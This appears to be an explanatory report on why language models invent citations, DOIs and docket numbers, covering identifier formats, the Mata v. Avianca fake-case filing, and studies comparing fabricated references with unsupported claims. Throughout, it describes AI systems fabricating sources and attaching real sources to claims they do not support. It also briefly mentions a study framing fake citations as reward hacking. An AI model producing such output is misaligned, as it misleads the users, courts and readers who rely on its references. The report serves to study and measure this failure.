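# Fabricated citations, DOIs and docket numbers: why language models invent identifiers, and whether automatic checks can catch them

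## What templated identifiers are, and the ways a reference can be false

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a punctuation mark, or a group of two or three digits. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. None of this involves checking a library catalogue or a court's files. Many products now give the model a search tool that does, but the model still writes the final answer token by token.

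*Hallucination* is the usual name for output that reads well but is false. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) compares it, for lay readers, to a phone's autocomplete, which sometimes fills a gap with an invented name or date because the word fits the sentence. References are among the best-documented cases. A model asked for sources may return a correctly formatted reference, with authors, journal, volume, page numbers and an identifier, for an article that does not exist.

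A *templated identifier* is a string with a fixed format and a variable part, which some authority has assigned to one particular thing: a DOI to an article, an ISBN to an edition of a book, a docket number to a lawsuit. The *variable part* is whatever the format leaves open. Someone has to know it, because it can't be worked out by reasoning about the article or the lawsuit. A *registry* is the authoritative list of the identifiers in use and what each one names, and an identifier *resolves* if looking it up in its registry returns a record. Changing one digit of a DOI makes it a different DOI, whereas ordinary sentences, or *free prose*, can be vague and still true, as in "A study from the late 1990s found something similar."

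### How the identifiers are built

| Identifier | Example | Fixed format | Variable part | Who assigns it | Where to look it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporter citation | 925 F.3d 1291 (D.C. Cir. 2019) | Volume, reporter, first page, court, year, in that order | Volume and page | The reporter's publisher | Westlaw, Lexis, free case-law sites |
| Docket number | 1:22-cv-01461-PKC | Office, year, case type, serial number, judge | Mainly the serial number | The court | The court's electronic filing system |
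| DOI | 10.3390/s18020479 | "10.", a registrant code, a slash, a suffix | Registrant code and suffix | Registration agency (prefix), publisher (suffix) | The DOI resolver |
| ISBN | 978-0-306-40615-7 | Thirteen digits in five elements | Publisher and edition numbers | National ISBN agency and publisher | Library and book-trade catalogues |
| US drug code (NDC) | 58151-155-77 | Ten digits in three segments | All three segments | FDA (first segment), drug firm (the rest) | FDA's NDC Directory |
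| PubMed number | 1 | A plain whole number | All of it | US National Library of Medicine | PubMed |
| Web address | A court's copy of an opinion | Host name, then a path | Mostly the path | Whoever runs the site | Only by requesting the page |

The reporter citation in the first row refers to a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, at page 1291 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series. A commercial publisher, West, prints the opinions in sequence, so the page number depends only on how much text came before. The volume number is easier to guess because volume numbers rise over time. Opinions run for many pages, so a citation to a page in the middle of one still leads to a real case.

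Courts number lawsuits as they arrive. In 1:22-cv-01461-PKC, the 1 stands for an office of the district court, 22 for the year, cv for a civil case, 01461 for the place in the sequence and PKC for the judge, P. Kevin Castel. Each court keeps its own series, so the number identifies a case only when combined with the court's name. A dispute that goes to appeal gets a second number. For example, the D.C. Circuit assigned the number 18-5302, in a docket entry dated 16 October 2018, to a dispute that had been 1:17-cv-01924-RC in the district court.

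A DOI (digital object identifier) joins a prefix to a suffix that the registrant, usually a publisher, chooses. *Numbering*, a 2017 chapter of the International DOI Foundation's handbook, calls the result an "opaque string" from which nobody should infer anything about the article. In *Constructing your DOIs*, Crossref, the main registration agency for scholarly publishers, recommends random suffixes, partly because a visible pattern can lead people and software to predict DOIs that nobody has registered.

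Crossref gives the DOI in the table as an example of a good, opaque suffix, but the suffix follows a readable pattern. Its publisher, MDPI, builds suffixes from the journal's abbreviation, the volume, the issue and the article number, so s18020479 is article 479 in volume 18, issue 2 of the journal *Sensors*. Anyone who has noticed the pattern can derive the DOI from the rest of the reference. How much of a DOI can be predicted therefore depends on the publisher, and a model that gets one right has not necessarily memorised it.

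ISBNs have more visible structure. The International ISBN Agency lists five elements: a prefix (978 or, less often, 979), a group of one to five digits for a country or language area, up to seven digits for the publisher, up to six for the publication, and a check digit. In the example, which comes from Dublin Core, an organisation that maintains metadata standards, 0 is the English-language group, 306 is the publisher, 40615 is the publication, and the final 7 is calculated from the other twelve digits. The group and publisher can be identified from the agency's range tables, but identifying the book requires a catalogue. Each format and each substantially revised edition gets its own ISBN, so the hardback and e-book of the same text have different numbers.

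A single wrong digit in a drug code can indicate a different dose. On the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) label for the cholesterol drug Lipitor, 58151-155-77 is a bottle of ninety 10 mg tablets and 58151-156-77 is a bottle of ninety 20 mg tablets. According to the FDA's *National Drug Code Directory (NDC)*, the agency assigns the first segment, which identifies the firm, and the firm assigns the other two, for the product and the package. The FDA updates the directory daily but leaves out several classes of listed drug, including animal drugs and blood products, so a code's absence doesn't prove it was invented. Under a final rule from the FDA (2026), codes will have twelve digits, split six, four and two. The FDA's *National Drug Code Format* sets the switch for 7 March 2033 and has firms pad the old segments with leading zeros, which would turn the code for the 10 mg bottle into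 058151-0155-77.

PubMed numbers have no internal structure. The US National Library of Medicine assigns them to records in its database of biomedical literature, and number 1 belongs to a 1975 paper on measuring formate in body fluids. Like DOIs and ISBNs, they can be looked up unambiguously. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, built a reference-fetching tool that relies on this property. The server behind the tool returns one record for each identifier, without ranking search results or using a language model.

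Web addresses have the loosest rules of the seven identifiers. The D.C. Circuit (2019) keeps the official text of *J.D. v. Azar*, the decision at 925 F.3d 1291, on its own server. The address consists of the court's host name followed by a path containing the year, the month and the docket number. Domain names are listed in a registry, but the site's operators choose whatever follows the host name and can change it later, and no public list records which paths have ever existed.

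### Five kinds of failure

A reader checking a reference needs to find out whether the cited source exists, whether the identifier belongs to it, and whether the source supports the claim. The answers are largely independent, so calling a reference "hallucinated" doesn't make clear which problem it has.

A *fabricated reference* is a reference to a work, case or item that does not exist. A *mismatched identifier* is a real identifier that belongs to something other than what is described beside it. A *misstated reference* is a reference to a real work with one or more details wrong, such as a co-author or a page number. An *unsupported claim* is a statement attributed to a real source that does not contain it. One reference can have several of these faults at once.

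An *omitted identifier* is a different kind of failure, because a blank field contains no false information. Omissions are also common. Rao and Callison-Burch asked three models with web search for reference entries on 931 papers, and the models left out the DOI in 16.0% of cases where one existed. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) tested four models under five sets of instructions and found that under one set the models frequently dropped the DOI or wrote "n/a", while under others they occasionally produced plausible but invalid DOIs. A blank is correct when a paper has no DOI, and only 70% of the heavily cited AI papers that Rao and Callison-Burch sampled had one. Scoring blanks as errors, or dropping them from the count, therefore measures something other than how often models make DOIs up.

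### The case of Varghese v. China Southern Airlines

*Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury suit in the federal district court in Manhattan, contains every kind of failure above except omission. Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty that governs airline liability. Mata's lawyer asked ChatGPT for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing, and put the answers in a court filing. The filing led with *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines Co., Ltd.*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019).

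The *Varghese* citation is correctly formatted, but it leads to a different case. Judge Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, dated 22 June, recorded that page 1339 of volume 925 falls inside *J.D. v. Azar*, which begins at page 1291. That case comes from the D.C. Circuit, not the Eleventh, and has nothing to do with airlines. It concerned a government policy that effectively barred unaccompanied migrant minors in federal custody from obtaining abortions (Justia, *J.D. v. Azar*, 2019). When the court demanded a copy of *Varghese*, the lawyers filed a purported excerpt bearing the docket number 18-13694, which belongs to *George Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*, a genuine Eleventh Circuit case. Castel (2023), in *Order to Show Cause*, had already reported on 4 May that the Eleventh Circuit's clerk found no party named Varghese or Vargese in any case since 2010, when the court's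 electronic filing system began.

*Varghese* is thus a fabricated reference with two mismatched identifiers. A lawyer who typed either number into a database would have got a real case back, and only the case name would have revealed the mismatch. The excerpt was less convincing. Its panel of judges included Patrick Higginbotham, who is real but sits on the Fifth Circuit, and its plaintiff changed from Susan Varghese, who was suing over a death, to Anish Varghese, whom the airline had refused to board because the flight was overbooked.

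Another invented case from the same filing, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, had three identifiers that belonged to three unrelated cases. The reporter citation belonged to *United States v. ISS Marine Services*, the docket number to *Cummins-Allison Corp. v. Kappos*, and the Lexis database number to *United States v. Baker*, a case from Michigan.

Castel's findings allow a rough test of which parts of a citation ChatGPT got right by form alone. He identifies what actually appears at the reporter citations of nine decisions that do not exist as cited: *Varghese*, *Petersen*, *Miller v. United Airlines*, and six authorities quoted inside *Varghese*. He gives the real case's year in eight instances, and it matches the year in the invented citation every time. The court matches in only five of the nine, and the page never belongs to the named case. One would expect this pattern if the model had learned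 the regular link between volumes and years but had no information about the page. Nine citations from one chatbot in 2023 are too few to support much more than that.

Six other authorities cited in *Varghese* have the right names and numbers but do not support the claims they are cited for. *In re Rimstat*, cited on the bankruptcy stay, is about sanctions for attorney misconduct. *In re PPI Enterprises* does not discuss the stay either, and the excerpt attributes it to the wrong appeals court, so the reference is misstated and the claim is unsupported. Looking up the identifier would not have caught the misuse of *Rimstat*, which could be found only by reading the case.

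People misstate references too. The order of 4 May gives the real case at page 1339 as "A.D. v Azar", while the June opinion gives it as *J.D. v. Azar*. The volume and page were correct, so the error would have delayed a reader by a few seconds.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's online database of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, counts these failures separately. Its entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. Castel's order of 4 May refers to six bogus decisions, meaning the ones whose text the lawyers had submitted. The counts of ten and six are both defensible, but they aren't comparable.

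### Where the definitions strain

A false reference can pair a real title with another paper's number. Separate checks that the work exists and that the number resolves would both pass, even though the number leads to the wrong paper. Anyone who can find the title can repair this mismatch, but when the title is invented too, as with *Varghese*, there is nothing to repair. Ansari, who calls the mismatch "identifier hijacking", examined 100 false citations that GPTZero, an AI-detection company, had found in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Ansari, the only coder, judged hijacking to be the main fault in 4 of them and a secondary one in 29. One citation had a valid number from the preprint server arXiv, but the number led to a paper with a different title and different authors. A reviewer who clicked the link would have seen a real paper and might have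 checked no further.

A reference that gives the preprint's DOI for the published article is harder to classify. The International DOI Foundation lets registrants give separate DOIs to a work, an edition and each published form of it, so the preprint and the article can be registered as two objects, though most readers consider them one paper. Rao and Callison-Burch agree with the readers and treat an entry that cites the preprint as citing a different version, not as hallucinated. This rule was hard to apply. Their data listed a preprint for only 5 of 247 AI papers, which must be a large undercount in a field where posting preprints is routine, and one of the patterns they counted as a genuine error was "arXiv preprint" given as the venue of a paper published at the conference ICML. Disputes over preprint and published DOIs were also one of the two main sources of disagreement between their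 automatic judge and their human annotator. The most sensible label is *misstated reference*, because the entry identifies the right work but the wrong version. If the relevant result changed between versions, the claim may also be unsupported.

A dead link that once worked is not a fabrication, although it produces the same error page as one. The error does not show whether someone reorganised the site or the page never existed. An archived copy, if there is one, can show that the page was real. DOIs are meant to reduce this problem, since the DOI stays fixed while the publisher updates the address behind it. Crossref acknowledges that this depends on publishers doing the updating. When they don't, a genuine DOI leads to a dead page. The registry still holds the record, so the DOI resolves in the sense used here, and only the link behind it is broken.

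A fabricated reference can name a real researcher. One of the NeurIPS citations credits "Nanda, N.", probably the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, with a 2023 piece on "induction heads in GPT-2". Nanda wrote on similar subjects that year, but Ansari reports that no work with the cited title exists. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* describes a related error, in which a model recombines surnames from the right field into a list of authors who never wrote the cited paper.

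The line between fabricated and misstated references is the hardest to draw. Another citation in Ansari's set lists nine power-systems researchers who did publish together in 2020, but gets the title, volume, issue and pages wrong. The names and year are enough to find a real paper, though the title describes something else. Two careful coders could classify this citation differently, depending largely on whether they judge it by what a reader could find with it or by what it says.

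Published studies draw this line in different places:

- *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, counts a reference as hallucinated if no authoritative source satisfies all its essential details: title, authors, link or identifier, venue and year. It exempts minor formatting slips and incomplete references.
- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of the computing-education literature, requires both that repeated searches turn up no valid publication record and that the reference contain verifiably fabricated details. Its coders began with 225 suspicious references, typically ones with a real title and the wrong authors, and removed every entry with a credible record.

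One citation in Ansari's set is to *MuSR*, a real paper on testing how models reason, but it omits two of the paper's authors, adds someone who was not involved, and gives the wrong conference and year. Ansari counts it as a hallucination, and it would also be one under *CiteAudit*'s definition. It would not count under the rule in *Testing Our Foundations*, because the paper exists. In this report it is a misstated reference. The same reference list can therefore yield very different "hallucination rates", so anyone comparing them across studies needs to know which rule produced each figure.

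Rao and Callison-Burch score each field of a reference separately. They call a wrong value *substituted* if it comes from another real paper or version, and *fabricated* if it has no source. The distinction helps with diagnosis, because a substituted value suggests that the model retrieved or recalled the wrong record, while a fabricated one suggests that it had no record to use.

The last hard case is the non-existent reference that people were already copying before chatbots. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay traces one with 43 citations in Google Scholar, some in papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Tay suspects human causes, such as someone merging two similar papers in memory or copying a reference list without checking it, but warns that the citing papers are so poor that even their dates may be wrong. The reference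 is fabricated whoever made it up, because the definition depends on whether the work exists. A model that repeats it today therefore outputs a fabricated reference that it did not invent.

Ansari and Tay disagree about whether models pick up such references from their training data. Ansari found one false NeurIPS citation, for a paper on estimating depth from images, also in the first version of another group's preprint, and infers that a model learned it from the preprint. Tay thinks this is unlikely in general, because any one error makes up a tiny fraction of the training data, and knows of no study that tests it. Ansari's example does not settle the question. The preprint's number dates it to December 2024, two years into the chatbot era, so its authors may have got the false citation from a chatbot themselves. A person may also have copied it from one paper into the other.

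## Are identifiers fabricated more often than prose, or only caught more often?

Invented citations are among the best-known errors of language models, so it is natural to suppose that models are worse at references than at other kinds of writing. That belief runs together three separate claims:

- Of the identifiers that models write, a larger share is wrong than of the statements they make in free prose.
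- When a model knows equally little about something, it is more likely to be wrong if it writes an identifier than if it writes a sentence.
- People and software notice a wrong identifier more often than a wrong sentence.

All three could be true at once. The last could also make the first look true when it is false. In that case, we could infer little about the accuracy of the surrounding text from a fall in the number of fake citations.

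### Why counts of incidents cannot separate the claims

A court order about a fake citation records an error that somebody caught. The number of such orders depends on how many citations people took from chatbots, how many of those were wrong, and how many of the wrong ones somebody noticed. Dividing by the number of citations written removes the first factor and leaves:

observed error rate = true error rate × chance of detection

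Suppose 10% of identifiers are wrong and readers catch 95% of those errors, while 20% of prose claims are wrong and readers catch 30% of those. The observed error rates are then 9.5% for identifiers and 6% for prose, so identifiers look about 1.6 times as unreliable as prose, although they are wrong half as often. Recovering the true ratio requires dividing 1.6 by the ratio of the two detection rates, about 3.2. Incident reports don't include that ratio, and they rarely give the total number of identifiers or claims written.

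Catching one error also leads people to others. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel found the misuse of *Rimstat*, a real case, while examining the invented *Varghese*. A judge has less reason to check a brief that misuses only real cases.

The bias is reversed in text that someone has already checked and corrected. The rate of remaining errors is the true error rate multiplied by the chance that an error escapes detection. With the same hypothetical numbers, 0.5% of the identifiers originally written would remain as errors, compared with 14% of the prose claims. A list of court sanctions therefore tends to exaggerate the share of errors that are fake citations, while an audit of published articles tends to understate it.

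### A half-remembered court decision

Suppose a model has retained that the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2019 on a policy about abortions for migrant minors in federal custody, but not where the opinion was printed. It could truthfully write "A federal appeals court considered this policy in about 2019". If it gives a reporter citation instead, the citation will almost certainly be wrong. Even if it gets the volume, 925, right, that volume has at least 1,339 pages, so a blind guess at the opinion's first page would succeed less than once in 1,300 tries.

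Part of this contrast comes from comparing a precise citation with vague prose, but prose can be precise too. If the model names the judge who wrote the opinion, it is choosing among a dozen or so people and will usually be wrong. A citation is even more likely to be wrong because there are far more possible answers and the format doesn't allow approximation.

None of this establishes that identifiers are wrong more often in practice, because a model can leave them out. Suppose a model lacks the necessary information for 20% of the cases it discusses, and describes and cites the other 80% correctly. If it guesses a citation for half of the cases it lacks information on, and every guess is wrong, then 11% of its citations are false. If it guesses for only a tenth of them, the figure is 2.4%. If it writes a sentence about every case, and 70% of the sentences it writes without the information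 are vague enough to be true, then 6% of its sentences are false. So even if a guessed identifier is much more likely to be wrong than a guessed sentence, the identifiers a model writes can be more or less accurate than its sentences, depending on how often it abstains, which has to be measured.

### Scoring the source and the sentence in the same output

The most useful studies check the same answers for both invented sources and claims that the sources don't support. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) held three-turn conversations with models about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding, and told the models to cite a source for each factual claim. For every subject except coding, they gave up to five claims from each answer to an automatic judge built around another language model. The judge searched the web, opened the cited source, including the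 full text of PDFs, and assessed whether the reference was real and correctly described and, separately, whether the source contained the claim.

Fan and colleagues published separate reference and content failure rates for the research questions, which they had generated from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Their printed instructions to the judge for the legal questions automatically fail a claim on content if its reference fails, and they describe the instructions for the research questions as similar. The content failures therefore include the reference failures, so the last two columns below subtract the reference failures from the content failures.

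| Model | Reference fails | Content fails, as published | Reference sound but content fails | Same, as a share of claims with sound references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking), no search | 28.1% | 73.8% | 45.7% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking), web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 45.2% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.3% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.5% | 24% |

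The subtraction seems sound. The overall hallucination rate counts claims that fail on either reference or content, and for these four set-ups it is at most 1.5 percentage points above the content-failure rate. We would expect a gap this small if nearly every claim that failed on reference also failed on content.

Unsupported claims outnumber bad references in every row, even after the subtraction. Web search removed more than three-quarters of the reference failures for both models. For Claude Opus 4.5, it also halved the share of claims that had a sound reference but unsupported content. For GPT-5.2, that share hardly changed, so a user who checked only whether its sources existed would have seen a large improvement and missed most of the remaining errors.

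This is the fairest of the comparisons discussed here because both verdicts use the same unit, one claim with its reference, but it still doesn't compare fabricated identifiers with false prose. The judge failed a reference for any wrong detail, so its failures include misstated references as well as fabricated ones. In one case it rejected a real article because the model had given the last page as 644 instead of 645. It also failed a claim if any part of it was missing from the source, so a true claim could fail. Each model repeated between 4% and 20% of its incorrect first-turn references in later turns, so one invention could count several times.

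In *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers found a similar gap in longer reports. They gave 130 research queries to 14 models with web search. Their software paired each sentence with the web address cited for it, and they scored each pair on whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For Claude Opus 4.5, 98.7% of links worked and 76.8% of factual checks passed. The figures were 100% and 47.7% for GPT-5.4, and 99.3% and 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini.

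The gap widened as the models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's factual score fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The scores for working links and relevant pages stayed above 92%. A model can therefore keep citing real, relevant pages while those pages support its claims less often.

Some of the factual failures may come from the pairing method. When a citation stood at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the model had not meant it to cover. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures. A working link, meanwhile, shows only that a page loads. A model with a search tool can copy the address from its results, so the high link scores don't show that it could have recalled the address. Not every system copies reliably.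 Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, estimated that 3% to 13% of the addresses from ten systems had never existed.

SourceCheckup, an evaluation that Wu and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, applies the same idea to health questions. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes an earlier version that generated questions like those on medical forums, collected the models' answers and sources, split each answer into statements, and checked the statements against the sources. It covered five models, 1,200 questions and more than 40,000 statement-source pairs. Most of the models struggled to produce relevant sources. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a later paper on health misinformation, reports SourceCheckup's finding that valid links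 did not guarantee fully supported answers, even when the model had retrieved documents before answering.

The share of failed statement-source pairs is not comparable with the share of invalid links. An answer with four statements and three sources could produce twelve pairs, and many could fail harmlessly, since a source for one statement need not support the others. SourceCheckup does show that in medicine, too, either kind of failure can occur without the other, but it doesn't measure whether models get identifiers wrong more often than prose.

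### What people left in Wikipedia articles

Wiki Education, which trains students and others to edit Wikipedia, looked at text that people had chosen to publish. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (January 2026) describes how staff ran 3,078 new articles from its programmes through Pangram, a detector of AI-written text. Pangram flagged 178 of them, and about half the staff then spent a month reviewing those articles.

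The reviewers had expected many citations to sources that didn't exist, but only 7% of the flagged articles, or about 12, had any. More than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification because they attributed plausible claims to real, relevant-looking sources that didn't support them. The reviewers could not tell from this whether the claims were true.

Failures here are counted by article, which alone can produce a wide gap because an article has many cited sentences and fails if any one of them does. If each of thirty sentences had an independent 5% chance of failing, 79% of articles would contain at least one failure. But Wiki Education also reports that in most of the flagged articles nearly every cited sentence failed, so counting by article doesn't fully explain the high figure.

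The 7% figure for fake sources may understate how many the chatbots produced. Some editors may have removed references they couldn't find before adding the chatbot's text to the article. Staff had also been spot-checking new editors' citations since ChatGPT appeared, mainly to see whether the sources were real. Both kinds of checking would remove fake sources more readily than unsupported sentences.

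Unsupported text was still the main worry six months later. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. When Pangram flags a participant's text, staff ask for the source passage that supports each claim before the text can go live. The organisation wants software that compares claims with sources across Wikipedia and is asking for ideas on how to build it.

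### References and prose in different tasks

In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) compared error rates across tasks instead of within one answer. They gave 10,923 prompts covering nine tasks to 14 models, all now old, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama. They calculated the share of items in each answer that a checking program could not confirm, then averaged those shares, excluding answers in which the model declined to respond.

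Three of the tasks bear on the question. In one, models wrote Python programs, and the researchers checked the name of each imported package against the Python Package Index, the main public registry. In another, models wrote biographies, which the researchers split into single facts. In the third, models gave scientific references, and the researchers looked up the titles in Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. GPT-4's error rates were 4% for package names, 13% for biographical facts and 33% for references. Thirteen of the 14 models were most accurate on package names and least accurate on references. The exception, a 7-billion-parameter model called RedPajama, was less accurate on biographical facts than on references.

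References were less accurate than prose, but package names, which also have to match a registry exactly, were more accurate. Package names may have been easier because the programs mostly import a few popular packages, which appear often in training data. The reference prompts, by contrast, asked for papers supporting false claims, such as that chloroquine can cure coronavirus. A suitable paper might not exist, so a model that complied would be more likely to invent one. GPT-4 declined about half of these requests, and its 33% figure applies only to the rest.

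The units also differ, since one is a package name, another a single fact and the third a paper title. Ravichander and colleagues did not check whether the real papers supported the claims, so a model could score well by citing an irrelevant paper that existed. *HALoGEN* still suits its purpose, which was to find out how errors vary from task to task. But because the prompts also differed so much in difficulty, the gap between 13% and 33% can't be attributed to the difference between prose and references.

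### How much easier false references are to catch

The chance of catching an error depends on whether somebody checks and whether the check reveals it. Once somebody checks, a fabricated reference is clearly easier to detect than an unsupported sentence. Anyone can look up a DOI in seconds, but judging whether a paper supports a sentence means reading the paper. In *HalluHard*, two postgraduate students needed around ten hours to annotate some 120 claims from ten answers. They checked both references and content, but Fan and colleagues attribute the time to understanding the papers before judging the content.

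Automatic checkers show a similar difference between references and content. The *HalluHard* judge agreed with the students' consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content verdicts. On a separate sample of 100 legal claims, a human annotator agreed with the judge on 94% of references and 86% of content verdicts. The students agreed with each other almost equally often on references (93.5%) and on content (92.5%). Many of their disagreements about whether a source existed came from incomplete references, especially those giving only an author and a year. A full identifier would have settled most of these disagreements.

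Even when a reference can be checked, people may not check it. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in scientific papers and call citations "the most measurable instance" of a wider problem. They searched for each title in large bibliographic databases and compared the share they couldn't find with the share before chatbots came into use. They estimated the number of invented references from the increase, so they didn't have to treat every missing title as a fabrication.

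Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations in submissions to arXiv passed its moderation, which is not designed to check reference lists. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated citations remained. Someone who looks up every reference might catch 95% of the fake ones, but journals and preprint servers catch far fewer. This weakens the simplest version of the detection argument, that fake references seem common because nearly all of them get caught. Fake references may still be much easier to catch than false prose, since the audit did not measure how many false sentences survive the same review.

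A field can also appear to have fewer fabricated citations because its sources are harder to check. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an experiment on how training and prompts affect invented citations, did not count a citation as fabricated if its checkers could neither confirm nor rule out that the source existed. Law had one of the lowest fabrication rates in the experiment, 17.87% under a neutral prompt, partly because the checkers couldn't verify some of its citations. Counting all unverifiable citations as fabricated did not change the experiment's main conclusion.

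### The best case on each side

The main argument that models really do get identifiers wrong more often is that identifiers are harder to guess. A model that only partly remembers a fact can still write a true sentence about it, but a partly remembered page number is wrong. Without web search, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave bad references for 28% and 39% of their research claims, which fits this argument because most of the papers they needed were presumably in their training data. A title is also easier to reconstruct than a DOI, because its words reflect the subject. Studies that check only titles may therefore miss many wrong identifiers attached to real papers.

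*HalluHard*, *Cited but Not Verified* and Wiki Education's review each checked the same text for missing sources and unsupported claims. They found far more unsupported claims, though the margin was modest for Claude Opus 4.5 without search. This is evidence against the idea that identifiers are fabricated more often than prose. A person who looked only for fake references would have missed most of the problems. Zhao and colleagues suggest that hallucinations are probably more common outside scientific citations, since science has good indexes and several layers of review, but they did not measure hallucinations elsewhere.

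The objection to this evidence is that an unsupported claim can still be true. A model can write a true sentence from memory and attach the wrong source to it, and these studies would count that as a failure of content. The studies show that invented sources are less common than misdescribed ones, especially when models can search, but not that models' prose is less accurate than their identifiers.

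When a model has equally little information about both, errors are very likely more common in identifiers than in prose, though this conclusion rests more on the format of identifiers than on experiments. Identifiers are also easier to check. It is still unclear whether a larger share of identifiers than of prose claims is wrong overall, and the answer probably depends on the type of identifier and whether the model has access to search.

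To test this directly, researchers would ask the same model about the same papers without search, sometimes for the DOI and sometimes for a fact in prose, and count refusals separately. *HalluHard* includes a partial version of this test, a side experiment in which Fan and colleagues asked short questions about little-cited papers using five templates: authors, institution, year, journal and DOI. But they had only 50 questions on such papers, so an even split would give about ten on DOIs, and they report the results by subject area instead of by template. Even in a larger version, researchers would need to choose the prose questions carefully. A DOI has millions of plausible values, compared with a few dozen for a year, so the error rate could be higher for DOIs simply because there are more possible answers.

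## Scholarly references, field by field

A reference to a journal article comes close to that test because it combines descriptive information about a paper (the title, journal and year) with largely arbitrary information about the same paper (the page numbers and DOI). If a model gets the journal right but the DOI wrong, the paper's obscurity can't explain the difference.

Some fields don't fit neatly on either side of this division. Many journals publish one volume a year, so the volume often follows from the year, and a monthly journal has only twelve possible issue numbers. Co-authors are harder to classify because their names look like descriptive information, but a paper's fifth author can't be worked out from its title.

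### Nine fields of 931 papers

Rao and Callison-Burch scored references field by field. They took 931 papers from forty journals and conferences in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each paper's title and first author, but not its year, journal, volume or DOI, and asked for its entry in BibTeX, a structured format that reference managers and typesetting programs can read. Each model answered once per paper with web search on, which produced 2,793 entries in total.

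Rao and Callison-Burch used four labels besides *substituted* and *fabricated*. A field was *correct* if it matched any citable version of the paper, *partially correct* if it overlapped with the true value, *missing* if the model omitted a value that exists, and *not applicable* if there was nothing to fill in. Software compared the entries with bibliographic databases and settled 93.6% of the applicable fields. A language model judged the rest. A human annotator rechecked 521 of the language model's verdicts and agreed with 80.4%.

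Overall, 83.6% of fields were correct, but only 50.9% of entries had every field right. The table gives the percentage of correct values for each field. "Popular" papers are the most cited ones from 2010 to 2022, "rarely cited" papers are in the bottom quarter for their journal or conference, and "recent" papers are from 2025 and 2026, mostly too late to be in the models' training data.

| Field | All papers | Popular | Rarely cited | Recent | Fall from popular to recent (points) |
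|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First author's surname | 91.1 | 97.3 | 90.4 | 79.8 | 17.5 |
| Type of publication | 91.1 | 99.4 | 92.0 | 72.4 | 27.0 |
| Year | 88.3 | 98.7 | 88.3 | 67.0 | 31.7 |
| Journal or conference | 87.6 | 97.4 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 30.4 |
| Volume | 83.3 | 89.8 | 82.5 | 57.2 | 32.6 |
| Title | 80.6 | 90.6 | 74.4 | 71.6 | 19.0 |
| Pages | 77.5 | 93.2 | 74.9 | 41.4 | 51.8 |
| DOI | 75.5 | 90.0 | 73.0 | 52.2 | 37.8 |
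| Issue number | 72.0 | 74.1 | 71.5 | 59.3 | 14.8 |

The author field scored highest, at 91.1%, and the DOI and issue number scored lowest, which is consistent with arbitrary fields being the weak ones. But the prompt supplied the first author's surname, and the main scoring checked nothing else in the author field, so that score measures copying more than recall. The prompt also supplied the title, yet only 80.6% of titles were scored correct, mainly because of small differences in formatting. Another 13.9% were partially correct.

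The year and the journal are fairer comparisons for the DOI, because the models had to supply all three themselves. The models scored about 12 points higher on each of them than on the DOI, a smaller gap than the one between the first author and the DOI.

### Blank fields and wrong ones

The models gave the right DOI in 75.5% of cases, a wrong one in 8.5%, and none in 16.0%. Most of the failures were therefore omissions, and about 90% of the DOIs that the models did write were correct.

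The issue number, last in the table, does much better when scored this way. The models omitted it in 24.9% of cases and got it wrong in only about 3%, so 96% of the issue numbers they wrote were correct. About 96% of the journal and conference names they wrote were also correct. Only 99 of the 2,793 entries named the wrong journal or conference or gave a name that the software couldn't match.

The models didn't invent all the wrong DOIs, either. Pages and publication type had the highest rates of fabrication, at 4.5% and 3.7%, so the models fabricated the DOI in at most 3.7% of cases. In at least another 4.8%, the DOI partly matched the right one or belonged to a different paper or version. The fabrication count may leave out made-up DOIs for papers that have none, because the label *not applicable* covers fields that the paper's true record lacks.

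Someone compiling a bibliography has to fill in any blanks, so for that person an 84% chance of getting any DOI is a real shortcoming. But a blank misleads nobody, and it is the easiest fault to repair. Rao and Callison-Burch's lookup tool corrected 49% of the blanks left by two of the models, compared with 18% of the fabricated values.

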